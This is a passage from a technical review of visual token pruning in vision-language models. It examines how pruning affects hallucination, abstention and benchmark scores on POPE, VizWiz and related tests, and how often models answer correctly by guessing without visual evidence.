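Oddly, the formula gives a neighbour more weight the less it resembles the original token. Identical tokens contribute equally, but at a similarity of 0.5 the neighbour gets two thirds of the weight.

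The paper also tested the stages separately at layer 10. The table gives MME perception scores, for which the unpruned model has 1,491.6.

| Visual tokens after layer 10 | 50% kept | 25% kept | 10% kept | 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning only | 1,496.3 | 1,476.3 | 1,411.1 | 1,325.4 |
| Pruning, then original tokens added | 1,496.4 | 1,483.4 | 1,488.3 | 1,473.7 |
| All three stages | 1,499.8 | 1,489.6 | 1,492.4 | 1,478.1 |

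When 5 percent of visual tokens were kept, pruning lowered the score by 166 points, and restoring original tokens recovered 148 of those points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the discarded tokens are mostly distractors, since restoring distractors should lower the score. *SeeMe* argues that restoring pruned tokens would also restore the noise, so it uses blended tokens, but the full method beats plain restoration by only about four points. The restored tokens have not been through the first ten layers, so they aren't identical to the ones that pruning removed, but they represent the same image patches.

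#### Results by model

With the full method applied at layer 14, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1,519.5 on MME perception, a gain of 28 points. STAR scored 1,512.4 by pruning at the same layer without blended tokens, so pruning alone can provide about three quarters of the gain. The researchers also used MME perception to compare layers and numbers of blended tokens, so their chosen settings may suit it better than other tests.

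On POPE's COCO photos the gains were smaller.

| Model | Accuracy, unpruned → SeeMe | F1, unpruned → SeeMe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.2 → 86.1% | 86.1 → 86.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 87.6 → 87.6% | 86.4 → 86.4% |
| INF-MLLM-7B | 88.3 → 88.5% | 88.4 → 88.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 86.4 → 86.8% | 85.9 → 86.3% |

Accuracy and F1 together allow an estimate of how often the model affirmed absent objects and missed present ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B affirmed roughly 21 percent of absent objects without pruning and 19 percent with SeeMe, while the share of present objects it found fell from about 92 to 91 percent. This is a modest reduction in object hallucination, with few added denials. The unpruned rate was unusually high, though. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the same unpruned model affirmed only about 5 percent of absent objects, so SeeMe would have had much less to correct there.

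*SeeMe* tests its pruning method only on yes/no questions, so it doesn't show how the method affects descriptions. The method barely speeds up the model, from 9.1 to 9.2 images per second.

### Gains that come from contrastive decoding

Some methods combine the removal of tokens with contrastive decoding. For each word, the model makes two predictions, one from the normal input and one from a degraded input that makes hallucination more likely. The method then subtracts the second from the first. If $p$ is the normal probability of a word, $q$ its probability with the degraded input and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction, the word's score is

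$$(1+\alpha)\log p-\alpha\log q.$$

Suppose a model describing a snowy lake gives "horse" a probability of 0.45 and "cloud" 0.40. With a degraded image it gives "horse" 0.60 and "cloud" 0.20, because it now depends more on what such scenes usually contain. With $\alpha=1$, the score is equivalent to $p^2/q$, which is 0.34 for "horse" and 0.80 for "cloud", so the model writes "cloud".

#### MINT

For each new word, *MINT* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2025) ranks the visual tokens by the attention they receive in the second layer and masks the lowest quarter in the later layers. The masked tokens stay in the cache, so the model can still use them for the next word. MINT also uses contrastive decoding, with a degraded input that contains no image.

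The paper tests masking with and without contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It reports accuracy and F1 for each part of POPE, and the last two columns of the table are derived from these scores.

| Visible visual tokens | Contrastive decoding | Accuracy | Present objects found | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | no | 82.1% | 76.3% | 12.1% |
| 432 | no | 82.4% | 75.0% | 10.2% |
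| 288 | no | 80.0% | 69.7% | 9.6% |
| 72 | no | 70.2% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
| 432 | yes | 85.7% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| 288 | yes | 83.9% | 72.8% | 5.1% |

Without contrastive decoding, the model shifted steadily towards "no" as more tokens were hidden, so it hallucinated less but made more false denials. Hiding a quarter of the tokens prevented slightly more false "yes" answers than it caused false denials, and accuracy rose by a quarter of a point. Beyond that, the added denials outnumbered the false "yes" answers prevented, and accuracy fell. Guo and colleagues also describe a small gain from light pruning and a large loss from heavy pruning.

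Nearly all of MINT's gain comes with contrastive decoding, which adds 3.4 points and reduces both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues don't report contrastive decoding with all 576 tokens visible, so it is unclear whether masking contributes anything to the combination. Part of the gain may also come from less random answers. Their models draw each word at random according to its probability, so they sometimes give the less likely answer. Contrastive decoding makes this rarer. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the unpruned model reached 87.0 percent without it.

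On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full method reduced hallucination but also lowered recall, the share of present objects that the model found, from about 81 to 78 percent. In long descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, recall rose from 70.9 to 77.1 percent while the hallucinated share of mentions fell from 16.1 to 14.2 percent. Masking half of the tokens instead of a quarter lowered that share to 11.3 percent and recall to 72.1 percent. These runs used only 100 photos, and all the MINT runs included contrastive decoding.

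#### VASparse

*VASparse* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mainly prunes text tokens. It drops about a tenth of the tokens the model has already written, preferring to keep those that attend strongly to the image. It masks visual tokens only in the degraded input, hiding a random half of them. It also penalises tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning, such as full stops.

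On LLaVA-1.5, with descriptions of up to 64 text tokens, the full VASparse method had a hallucinated share of 5.8 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for ordinary beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once. VASparse also uses beam search, but without contrastive decoding its share was 6.9 percent, worse than beam search alone. The paper doesn't give CHAIR recall with these results, but it reports a small rise in F1 when the descriptions are checked against POPE's object lists, which makes a large loss of recall unlikely.

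Zhuang and colleagues also found that pruning visual tokens increased hallucination. When FastV kept 75 percent of the tokens, the hallucinated share was 8.5 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for greedy decoding without pruning. Tan and colleagues found that FastV reduced hallucination in longer descriptions from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The difference may be partly due to the 64-token limit on the shorter descriptions, which cuts them off before the part where errors are most common, so a pruned model would gain nothing by ending its description early.

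#### CRoPS: removing tokens to provoke hallucination

CRoPS instead removes tokens to produce degraded predictions, which it subtracts from the model's normal prediction. The normal prediction uses the full input, and the degraded ones come from two copies of the model that receive less evidence. The first copy loses the most attended visual tokens and keeps the least attended ones. The second loses all visual tokens and the most attended text tokens, from both the prompt and the text written so far.

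The method uses the second copy because the image affects the model's predictions less as the text grows. Anand and colleagues compared next-word predictions with and without the image and found that the difference shrinks considerably during a description. Late in the text, a copy without the image predicts almost the same words as the full model because the text already written describes the picture, so subtracting that copy's predictions corrects very little. Removing the key text tokens as well takes away this indirect evidence. The paper reports a 20 percent improvement in CHAIR scores, with tests on three families of models.

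CRoPS removes tokens to cause hallucination and PruneHal removes them to prevent it, but their results are consistent. CRoPS takes the most attended tokens away from its degraded copies, whereas PruneHal keeps those tokens. Keeping only the least attended tokens also increased hallucination in *PruneHal*'s experiments.

### Separating distractors from evidence

A token can only mislead a model if it influences the output. In each layer, that influence is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. PruneHal, STAR and MINT discard the tokens with the lowest attention weights, which are unlikely to be strong distractors. A patch that makes the model report a chair that isn't there would probably receive high attention, so a selector that ranks tokens by attention would keep it.

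In the deletion experiments on RePOPE, removing certain parts of an image made a false answer disappear, so misleading regions do exist. But those parts were selected by their effect on the answer, not by attention. Pruning could still help by removing many weak distractors at once, or by leaving more attention for the remaining tokens. The experiments above don't directly support either explanation, and SeeMe's results with restored tokens are evidence against the idea that the discarded tokens are mostly harmful.

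A direct test would use the same photos and delete the same number of tokens in each of three conditions: tokens of the object in question, tokens that the pruning method identifies as misleading, and random tokens from elsewhere. It would count false "yes" answers and denials separately. Removing distractors should reduce false "yes" answers and leave denials unchanged. If deleting random tokens reduced false "yes" answers just as much, the pruning method would not be finding distractors. For descriptions, the test would also need to measure recall at a fixed length, so that a model could not improve its score by stopping before it mentions the objects to which it assigns the lowest probability.

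## Whether models choose "unknown" when visual evidence is missing

POPE allows only "yes" or "no" answers, so its results don't show whether a model would choose "unknown" when visual evidence is missing. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models that third option. They did so because deleting most of the visual tokens in a simpler experiment had hardly changed the models' POPE scores.

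### Random token removal on POPE

Lan and colleagues tested models on 300 POPE questions after deleting a random 25, 50 or 75 percent of the visual tokens output by the image encoder. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy fell roughly linearly as more tokens were deleted, but only by about three points at 75 percent. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B showed no steady decline, and both did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with all of them present. Three points on 300 questions is nine answers, so gains this small are probably due to chance.

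The questions were also fairly easy. The unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 94 percent of them correctly, compared with 87 percent of the 9,000 questions in Tan and colleagues' tests. Random selection lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in those tests, but it kept only 64 tokens, less than half of the 144 that remain when 75 percent of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are removed.

Lan and colleagues doubted that POPE requires detailed visual evidence because the loss was small. But random removal rarely deletes a whole object. If each token has a 75 percent chance of being deleted, an object that covers ten tokens loses all of them about 6 percent of the time, and one that covers twenty loses all of them about 0.3 percent of the time. Most objects keep a few tokens, and in Tan and colleagues' experiment, restoring eight object tokens recovered most of the lost answers.

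Lan and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the image encoder. They divided the grid of tokens into 16 blocks and compared the tokens within and between blocks at every layer. In early layers, tokens from the same block resembled each other more than tokens from different blocks, but by layer 23 this difference had almost disappeared. The effective rank stayed high for the first 12 layers and then dropped sharply. Lan and colleagues suggest that the encoder mixes the regions of the image, which would make any one region easier to lose.

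Some mixing certainly happens, but high similarity doesn't prove that the tokens have become interchangeable. A component shared by all tokens would raise every similarity without changing the differences between them. Thorough mixing is also hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' control, in which adding eight discarded tokens from outside the object recovered almost nothing.

### Adding an "unknown" option

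For the three-option test, Lan and colleagues either blacked out the top half and the bottom-left quarter of the image or blended it with random noise, which made up 75 percent of the mix. In a condition they call "no image", they gave the model a completely black picture, because some of the models don't accept a question without an image. The table gives the share of the 300 questions that each model answered with "unknown".

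| Model | Original photo | Three quarters black | 75% noise | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |

Lan and colleagues offered the "unknown" option only with degraded images, not with pruned tokens. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about pruning, because a model can detect black areas and noise, but pruning leaves nothing to detect.

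LLaVA-1.5-7B, which most pruning papers use, never chose "unknown" under any condition. Size alone doesn't explain which models did, since Gemma-3-12B chose it far more often than Qwen3-VL-8B. The two models that frequently chose "unknown" did so mainly when noise covered the whole picture. When most of the picture was black, all the models usually gave a definite answer.

Those definite answers were mostly "no". With three quarters of the photo black, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "no" for 39 percent of the objects that were in the original and "yes" for 5 percent of those that were not. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 33 percent and 1 percent of the questions it answered. The black area could easily have hidden an object, so "unknown" would often have been the better answer.

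The all-black picture is a less fair test, because the questions ask whether an object is in the image, and "no" is a defensible answer when the image is a black rectangle. LLaVA-1.5-7B and all three Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to every question about it, which POPE scores as 50 percent.

#### What the models gave up by abstaining

Abstention helps only if the model uses it on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Lan and colleagues also tested the degraded images with only two options, which allows a rough check. With 75 percent noise, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60 percent when it had to choose between "yes" and "no". With "unknown" available, it answered 15 percent of all questions correctly and 4 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. If the answers it still gave were the same in both tests, it got about 56 percent of the skipped questions right when forced to choose, which is little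 better than chance, so abstaining on them was sensible.

With 50 percent noise, the same model abstained on 8 percent of the questions and its accuracy fell from 89 to 83 percent. By the same reasoning, it would have answered about three quarters of the skipped questions correctly. At this noise level, Gemma-3-12B abstained on 36 percent of the questions and its accuracy fell from 78 to 51 percent.

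A model that abstains readily can still be unreliable when it does answer. With 75 percent noise, Gemma-3-12B said "yes" every time it didn't abstain, even when the object was absent, and about 40 percent of those answers were wrong.

#### The same black picture in a description

LLaVA-1.5-7B said "no" to every object when asked about a black picture, but it didn't say the picture was empty when asked to describe it. In Lan and colleagues' tests on AMBER, 64 percent of its descriptions of the black picture named an object that was not in the original photo. The figure was 96 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and almost 100 percent for Gemma-3-12B, but only 5 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B and zero for InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B-D. Lan and colleagues caution that the scoring software may contribute to such extreme values, but the gap between the two kinds of request is very large for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Unlike a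 yes/no question, a request for a description presupposes that there is something to describe.

Blackening only part of the picture had a milder effect. With three quarters of it black, the share of annotated content covered by LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions fell from 49 to 37 percent, and the hallucinated share of its object mentions rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Omission increased more than hallucination, as it did when FastV pruned the same model.

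### Masked and replaced objects

Blackening most of a photo hides both objects and their surroundings. To separate the two, Lan and colleagues selected POPE photos that contained the object asked about and in which software could locate and outline it. They made three versions of each photo: one with only the object's pixels blackened, one with a black box covering the whole object, and one in which an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one. After manual checks, 117 photos remained. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered with "yes".

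| Model | Original | Black mask | Black box | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94% | 67% | 46% | – |

When the object is replaced, "yes" is false, but LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" for 63 percent of the photos. When a black mask covers the object, a "yes" is harder to judge because the mask has the object's outline, and a black giraffe shape in a field is decent evidence of a giraffe. Even with a box, the most accurate answer might be that something is hidden, but this test allowed only "yes" or "no".

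The high rates are partly specific to POPE. On MME, which also asks about things like number, colour and position, LLaVA-1.5-7B's "yes" rate fell from 74 percent to 48 percent with the mask and 20 percent with the box. This may be because a scene can suggest that a baseball glove is present without suggesting its colour.

The models' probabilities moved more than their answers did. Lan and colleagues computed the margin

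$$\Delta=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$$

for each photo. The average fell from 4.56 for the original to 2.20 with the mask and 1.14 with the box, which corresponds to odds for "yes" of about 96 to 1, 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. They don't attribute these averages to a particular model. Masking evidently removed much of the support for "yes", though often not enough to change the answer. With the all-black picture the average margin was close to zero.

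Lan and colleagues also replaced the yes/no question with a request to list the most likely objects. The object's name had a median rank of 85 among all possible first tokens, and 458 after the editor replaced the object. They take the low rank in the original photo as a sign that the models represent the object only weakly. But a list can start with any object in the photo, or with an article or a number, so a rank of 85 for the first token is weak evidence of a weak representation. The drop after replacement is better evidence that the object affects the output.

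### Why masking leads to "yes" and token removal to "no"

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 87 percent of the masked objects. It did so for only 33 percent when Tan and colleagues removed every token of an object from a coverage-selected set, and for 5 percent when FastV removed the object. Traces left by the encoder can't explain this difference. The encoder never receives a masked object's pixels, so such traces would favour "yes" after token removal, not after masking.

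No experiment has tested why the two interventions differ. One possible reason is that a mask leaves the kitchen around the kettle intact, while heavy pruning discards most of the kitchen too. LLaVA-1.5-7B's "yes" rate for present objects falls as Lan and colleagues hide more of the photo, from 87 percent with a mask to 71 percent with a box, 61 percent with three quarters of the photo black, and zero with all of it black. These figures come from different sets of questions, so they only suggest a trend.

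In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment, replacing only the object's tokens made LLaVA-1.5-7B name the object far less often, which is a reason to doubt that the surroundings explain everything. But the task was different, and a model that doesn't name a kettle unprompted might still answer "yes" when asked about one.

The black patch itself could also encourage a "yes". The model may recognise the object's shape if the patch leaves the outline visible, or assume the object is behind the patch if it covers everything. Qwen3-VL-8B affirmed 84 percent of the objects under a black box but only 34 percent after replacement, even though replacement left the surroundings at least as complete, so the scene alone can't explain its answers under the box. The gap was only eight points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so this explanation fits Qwen3-VL-8B better.

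The objects differed too. Lan and colleagues kept only objects that software could clearly locate, and LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 97 percent of them in the original photos. The unpruned model recognised only 68 percent of the objects that FastV removed completely. A model is presumably more likely to answer "no" about objects that are harder to recognise, under any treatment.

A two-by-two experiment would separate most of these causes. Researchers could use the same photos with and without a black mask, and either keep all 576 tokens or delete only those that cover the object. If the model denied the object after deletion but affirmed it under the mask, with the same surroundings visible, the black patch would explain the difference. If it affirmed the object in both cases, the denials after ordinary pruning would probably come from losing the surroundings. Adding "unknown" to the prompt would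 also show whether the model chooses it, which the earlier test left open.

### VizWiz scores that rise after pruning

VizWiz, a common pruning benchmark, contains many questions with no answer in the image. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), Gurari, Li and colleagues collected about 31,000 photos that blind people took with their phones, each with a spoken question such as what kind of soup a can contains. Ten crowd workers answered each question and could reply that the photo was unsuitable or the question unanswerable. At least half of the workers gave one of those replies for 28.6 percent of the questions. For the 2020 version, *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) puts the share at 27 percent of the training questions and 32 percent of the validation questions.

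LLaVA-1.5's standard prompt for VizWiz includes an instruction to reply "Unanswerable" when the information is insufficient. VizWiz is therefore one of the few common tests in which a pruned model can get credit for abstaining. Baek and colleagues report these scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens on VizWiz and on two tests that consist of answerable questions, VQAv2 (ordinary photos) and TextVQA (text in photos).

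| Selector, 64 tokens | VizWiz | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 50.1 | 78.5 | 58.2 |
| AgilePruner | 54.0 | 75.5 | 56.0 |
| PruMerge+ | 53.7 | 71.3 | 52.0 |
| DivPrune | 53.6 | 74.1 | 54.5 |
| VisPruner | 53.3 | 72.7 | 55.8 |
| VisionZip | 52.9 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| SparseVLM | 49.4 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| FastV | 49.1 | 55.9 | 51.6 |
| PDrop | 46.3 | 56.3 | 49.2 |

With DivPrune, the VizWiz score rose by 3.5 points while scores on the other two benchmarks fell by about four. The VizWiz score was still 53.3 with only 32 tokens, one eighteenth of the image tokens. With FastV, the score fell by almost 23 points on VQAv2 but only one on VizWiz. Some feature of VizWiz makes its scores less sensitive to pruning.

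More "unanswerable" replies would produce this pattern. If 30 percent of the questions are unanswerable and DivPrune lowers the model's score on the answerable ones by 4.4 points, as it did on VQAv2, the score on the unanswerable questions would have to rise by about 22 points to give the observed total. That is a large change, but such replies have moved VizWiz scores before. When Gurari and colleagues fine-tuned an older model on VizWiz, its overall accuracy rose from 13.7 to 46.6 percent. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 7 to 78 percent, which accounts for about three quarters of the total gain when question types are weighted by frequency.

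It is unclear whether this also explains the gain after pruning. Baek and colleagues' main results don't separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and no such breakdown has turned up elsewhere. Other possible causes are that pruning removes distracting background from poorly framed photos, or that it makes the model's answers shorter and closer to the crowd workers' wording.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, show how a rising score can hide losses. If each answer is either right or wrong, then

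$$\frac{\text{accuracy after pruning}}{\text{accuracy before}}=\text{share of right answers preserved}+\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected}}{\text{right answers before}}.$$

For DivPrune on VizWiz, the left side is 53.6 divided by 50.1, or 1.07. If the pruned model preserved 90 percent of the answers that were right before, it lost five points on those questions and gained 8.5 points on questions it used to get wrong. These figures are approximate because VizWiz gives partial credit.

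Their own measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that such losses occur. They sorted the questions that the unpruned model answered correctly into three groups, according to how often the answer survived random pruning, and weighted the groups equally. By this measure, SparseVLM preserved 84 percent of the correct VizWiz answers at 64 tokens, and DivPrune preserved 72 percent. Yet DivPrune has the higher VizWiz score in Baek and colleagues' table. The figures come from separate experiments, and the equal weighting makes hard questions count for more than their share. Even so, the results indicate that a selector can score well by correcting some wrong answers while losing some right ones. Li, Chen and colleagues note that VizWiz results depend on how the evaluation handles unanswerable questions.

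Anyone who runs a model on the VizWiz test set can easily count its "unanswerable" replies before and after pruning, even though the labels are hidden and a server does the scoring. The 4,319 validation questions have labels, which mark 1,382 of them as unanswerable, so researchers could also check which kind of question gained such replies.

Even a clear rise in "unanswerable" replies would not show that the pruned model can detect missing visual evidence, because crowd workers judged each question from the full photo. If pruning removes the label of a soup can, "unanswerable" is the correct reply to a question about the soup, but VizWiz marks it wrong because the label was legible in the photo. A model that replied "unanswerable" more often regardless of the question would also gain points on the blurred photos, even if it could not detect that tokens were missing. A proper test would need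 answerability labels based on the tokens that the model kept.

### Abstention by larger models with the full input

If models rarely abstain even when nothing has been pruned, pruning is unlikely to be the only obstacle to abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested abstention without pruning in three models from 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Its benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, about 45 percent of them unanswerable. The researchers made these by altering answerable questions, some of them exam-style questions in science, engineering and medicine and others about long documents. Some changes affect the image, such as masking or blurring it, and others affect the question, such as asking about an object that isn't there.

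The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. The standard prompt allowed models to abstain but did not encourage it. The stricter prompt described consequences for wrong answers.

| Model | Exam questions: standard → strict | Documents: standard → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 → 41.7% | 17.0 → 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 → 37.2% | 2.0 → 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0 → 18.2% | 3.6 → 37.9% |

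Under the standard prompt, all three models answered nearly all of the unanswerable exam questions. Under the strict prompt, they answered considerably fewer, with a modest loss of accuracy on answerable exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on those fell from 60.7 to 59.7 percent, and GPT-5's fell by 6.5 points. Madhusudhan and colleagues infer that the models have some signal of uncertainty that they don't use by default.

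How often a model abstained depended on the kind of evidence that was missing. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on exam questions with the strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning. It abstained in 79 percent of cases when the question made no sense for the image, but in only 26 percent when they had cropped the image or masked parts of it, for example by covering at least 70 percent of it with black rectangles. When they darkened or blurred the image or laid thick bars over it, the model abstained in 43 percent of cases. The cropped or masked group has only 80 questions and the last group only 60, so the difference between them is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with Qwen3-VL-32B choosing "unknown" more often under noise than under black.

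On documents, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained in 86 percent of cases when Madhusudhan and colleagues hid pages or removed figures and text. They attribute the pattern to how clearly the input shows that something is missing. A blank page is an obvious gap, whereas a cropped diagram may look complete. Token pruning leaves no visible gap, so by this account models should abstain even less often, but MM-AQA doesn't include pruned models.

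The way the benchmark was built also suggests that recognising missing evidence and abstaining because of it are separate steps. Two vision-language models checked every altered question before it entered the benchmark. If both judged it unanswerable, it was accepted, and if they disagreed, a person decided. The checkers came from the same model families as the models tested later. Such models could evidently recognise many questions as unanswerable when asked to judge them, yet they answered those same questions under the standard prompt.

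Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on exam questions when Madhusudhan and colleagues asked it to assess which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. It abstained on 62.8 percent of the unanswerable questions and answered 64.3 percent of the answerable ones correctly, both higher than with the standard prompt. On documents, it abstained on 82.8 percent of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 67.3 to 46.4 percent.

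## Correct answers that do not depend on the kept tokens

A model that answers instead of abstaining will sometimes be right about things that pruning has removed. If someone asks whether the stove in a kitchen photo is on, "no" is a good guess even when none of the stove's tokens are left, because most stoves in photos are off. Suppose 95 of 100 stoves in a test are off. A model that always answers "no" scores 95 percent but misses all five stoves that are on.

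Tests give a correct guess the same credit as an answer drawn from the image. A high score after pruning could therefore mean that the selector kept the right tokens or that the answers were easy to guess. Guesses rely on what is usually true, so they fail on unusual photos, which are often the ones a user needs help with.

### Answers lost and answers gained

Li, Chen and colleagues designed PAA-Bench, an evaluation framework from October 2026, to separate the answers that pruning breaks from those it corrects. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the unpruned model, $\ell$ the share of its right answers that become wrong after pruning, and $g$ the share of its wrong answers that become right. The accuracy after pruning is

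$$a' = a - a\,\ell + (1-a)\,g.$$

Suppose the unpruned model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Pruning makes 70 of these answers wrong and corrects 60 of the other 300, so $\ell=0.1$ and $g=0.2$. Accuracy falls only from 70 to 69 percent, although a tenth of the originally correct answers are now wrong.

Real results can come close to this. On Qwen3-VL-8B with 20 percent of the visual tokens kept, Li and colleagues report gains of 7.76 percent and losses of 8.85 percent. These are most likely shares of all questions, because a model with 80 percent accuracy that loses 8.85 points preserves 88.9 percent of its right answers, and the three best selectors preserved 88.5 to 89.6 percent on average at this budget. If so, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points while about one question in six switched between right and wrong. On LLaVA-1.5, the gains were about half to two thirds as large as the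 losses.

Li and colleagues argue that gains also distort the ranking of selectors. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens, CDPruner kept 96.9 percent of the unpruned model's score and SparseVLM kept 88.1 percent, but SparseVLM preserved more of the right answers (93.3 percent against 89.3). Gains can't fully explain this, because a model that preserves 93.3 percent of its right answers keeps at least 93.3 percent of its former accuracy. The two sets of figures must come from different scoring rules or different runs. The 88.1 percent uses each benchmark's original metric, and some metrics, such as F1 on POPE, fall faster than accuracy when a model says more objects are absent.

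### Questions that survive a random choice of tokens

When an answer stays correct after pruning, the selector's choice of tokens may not be the reason. To check this, Li and colleagues took the questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly and pruned each image ten times, keeping a different random set of tokens each time. They call a question easy if at least eight of the ten answers are still right, medium if four to seven are, and hard if three or fewer are.

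With LLaVA-1.5 and 64 tokens, more than 80 percent of these questions were easy on POPE, MME and the English version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning. On TextVQA, where the model must read text in a photo, 48 percent were hard with 64 tokens and 61 percent with 32. Ten trials give only a rough estimate for a question near a boundary, but when Li and colleagues repeated the sorting on three benchmarks with 40 new trials, about 89 percent of the assignments stayed the same.

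Many questions survive because random pruning rarely removes a whole object, as in Lan and colleagues' tests. Suppose an image has $M$ tokens, any one of $N$ tokens is enough to answer the question, and the random set contains $B$ tokens. The chance that it includes at least one useful token is

$$p_N = 1-\binom{M-N}{B}\Big/\binom{M}{B}.$$

If 64 of 576 tokens are kept at random, the chance of keeping at least one useful token is 11 percent when one token is useful, 70 percent when ten are, and 91 percent when twenty are. A question with many useful tokens can therefore be easy to answer without guessing.

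The formula gives zero when no token is useful, so it doesn't account for guessing. But a question that the model can answer from its wording alone will also pass all ten trials. POPE has many similar questions, since more than half of the unpruned LLaVA-1.5's correct answers there are "no", meaning that the object is absent. Most of these answers should stay correct whichever tokens are kept, although a ninth of the image is weak evidence that the whole image contains no chair.

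For harder questions, the ten trials show how much the answer can depend on which tokens are kept. These five cases are among nine that Li and colleagues chose as illustrations and published in full. The unpruned model answered all of them correctly.

| Model and question | Right answer | Answers in ten random trials |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, what a truck sells | ice cream | ice cream 7, food 2, coffee 1 |
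| LLaVA-1.5-7B, colour of a handkerchief | orange | white 6, blue 2, orange 1, brown 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, colour of a sign | red | red 4, white 3, yellow 2, black 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, colour of a pen | blue | blue 5, black 2, yellow 2, red 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, contents of a bowl | tomatoes | coffee 4, tomatoes 2, peaches 2, apples 1, fruit 1 |

Across the 90 trials for the nine cases, no model replied that it couldn't tell. Qwen3-VL-8B called the pen blue in half of its trials, but black or yellow with other sets of 38 tokens. A user who saw only one of the blue answers would have no reason to doubt it.

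Pruning appears more damaging on tasks that leave little room for guessing. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 95 percent of its average performance on eight common benchmarks when a random 144 tokens were kept. When the model had to draw a box around a described object, it retained only 23 percent of its unpruned performance after 77.8 percent of the tokens were removed at random. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together, and a guess rarely achieves that. Some of the loss may come from disturbed position numbers, which affect this task in particular, rather than from missing evidence.

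A model can also answer correctly without the kept tokens and without guessing, because its text tokens absorb visual information in earlier layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B performed close to its original level on MME when they removed every visual token at layer 16 of the language model, and on TextVQA when they did so at layer 24. This absorption may explain how SparseVLM, which prunes inside the language model, can preserve 90 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's correct answers on MMBench with only four visual tokens left at the end. An answer that stays correct after random token removal is therefore better evidence of guessing when pruning happens before the language model.

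### Right answers without any image

Removing the image altogether is a more direct way to find guesses. Li and colleagues took questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly with all its image tokens, pruned each image at random five times, and called a question a stable correction if all five answers were right. Then they asked the same questions without an image. Averaged over GQA, POPE and MMBench, the model still got about 45 percent of the stable corrections right when they came from pruning to 196 tokens, and about 76 percent when they came from pruning to 16. There were also more stable corrections at 16 tokens than at 196.

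Li and colleagues interpret this as the model relying more on text as visual evidence decreases. Some of the increase is inevitable, because a model with fewer visual tokens behaves more like a model with none, and at zero tokens the share would be 100 percent. POPE probably adds to the increase, because a false "yes" that changes to "no" under pruning counts as a correction, and LLaVA-1.5 would probably also answer "no" without an image. Even so, about three quarters of the stable gains at 16 tokens are answers the model could have given without the photo. At 196 tokens, more than half of the gains have some other cause, such as the removal of distractors.

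The control covers only answers that pruning corrected, but answers that stay correct after pruning can also be guesses. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models from 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos, and didn't mention that anything was missing. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 48 percent without the images and 76 percent with them. Part of the 48 percent is luck, since picking one of four options at random would give 25 percent.

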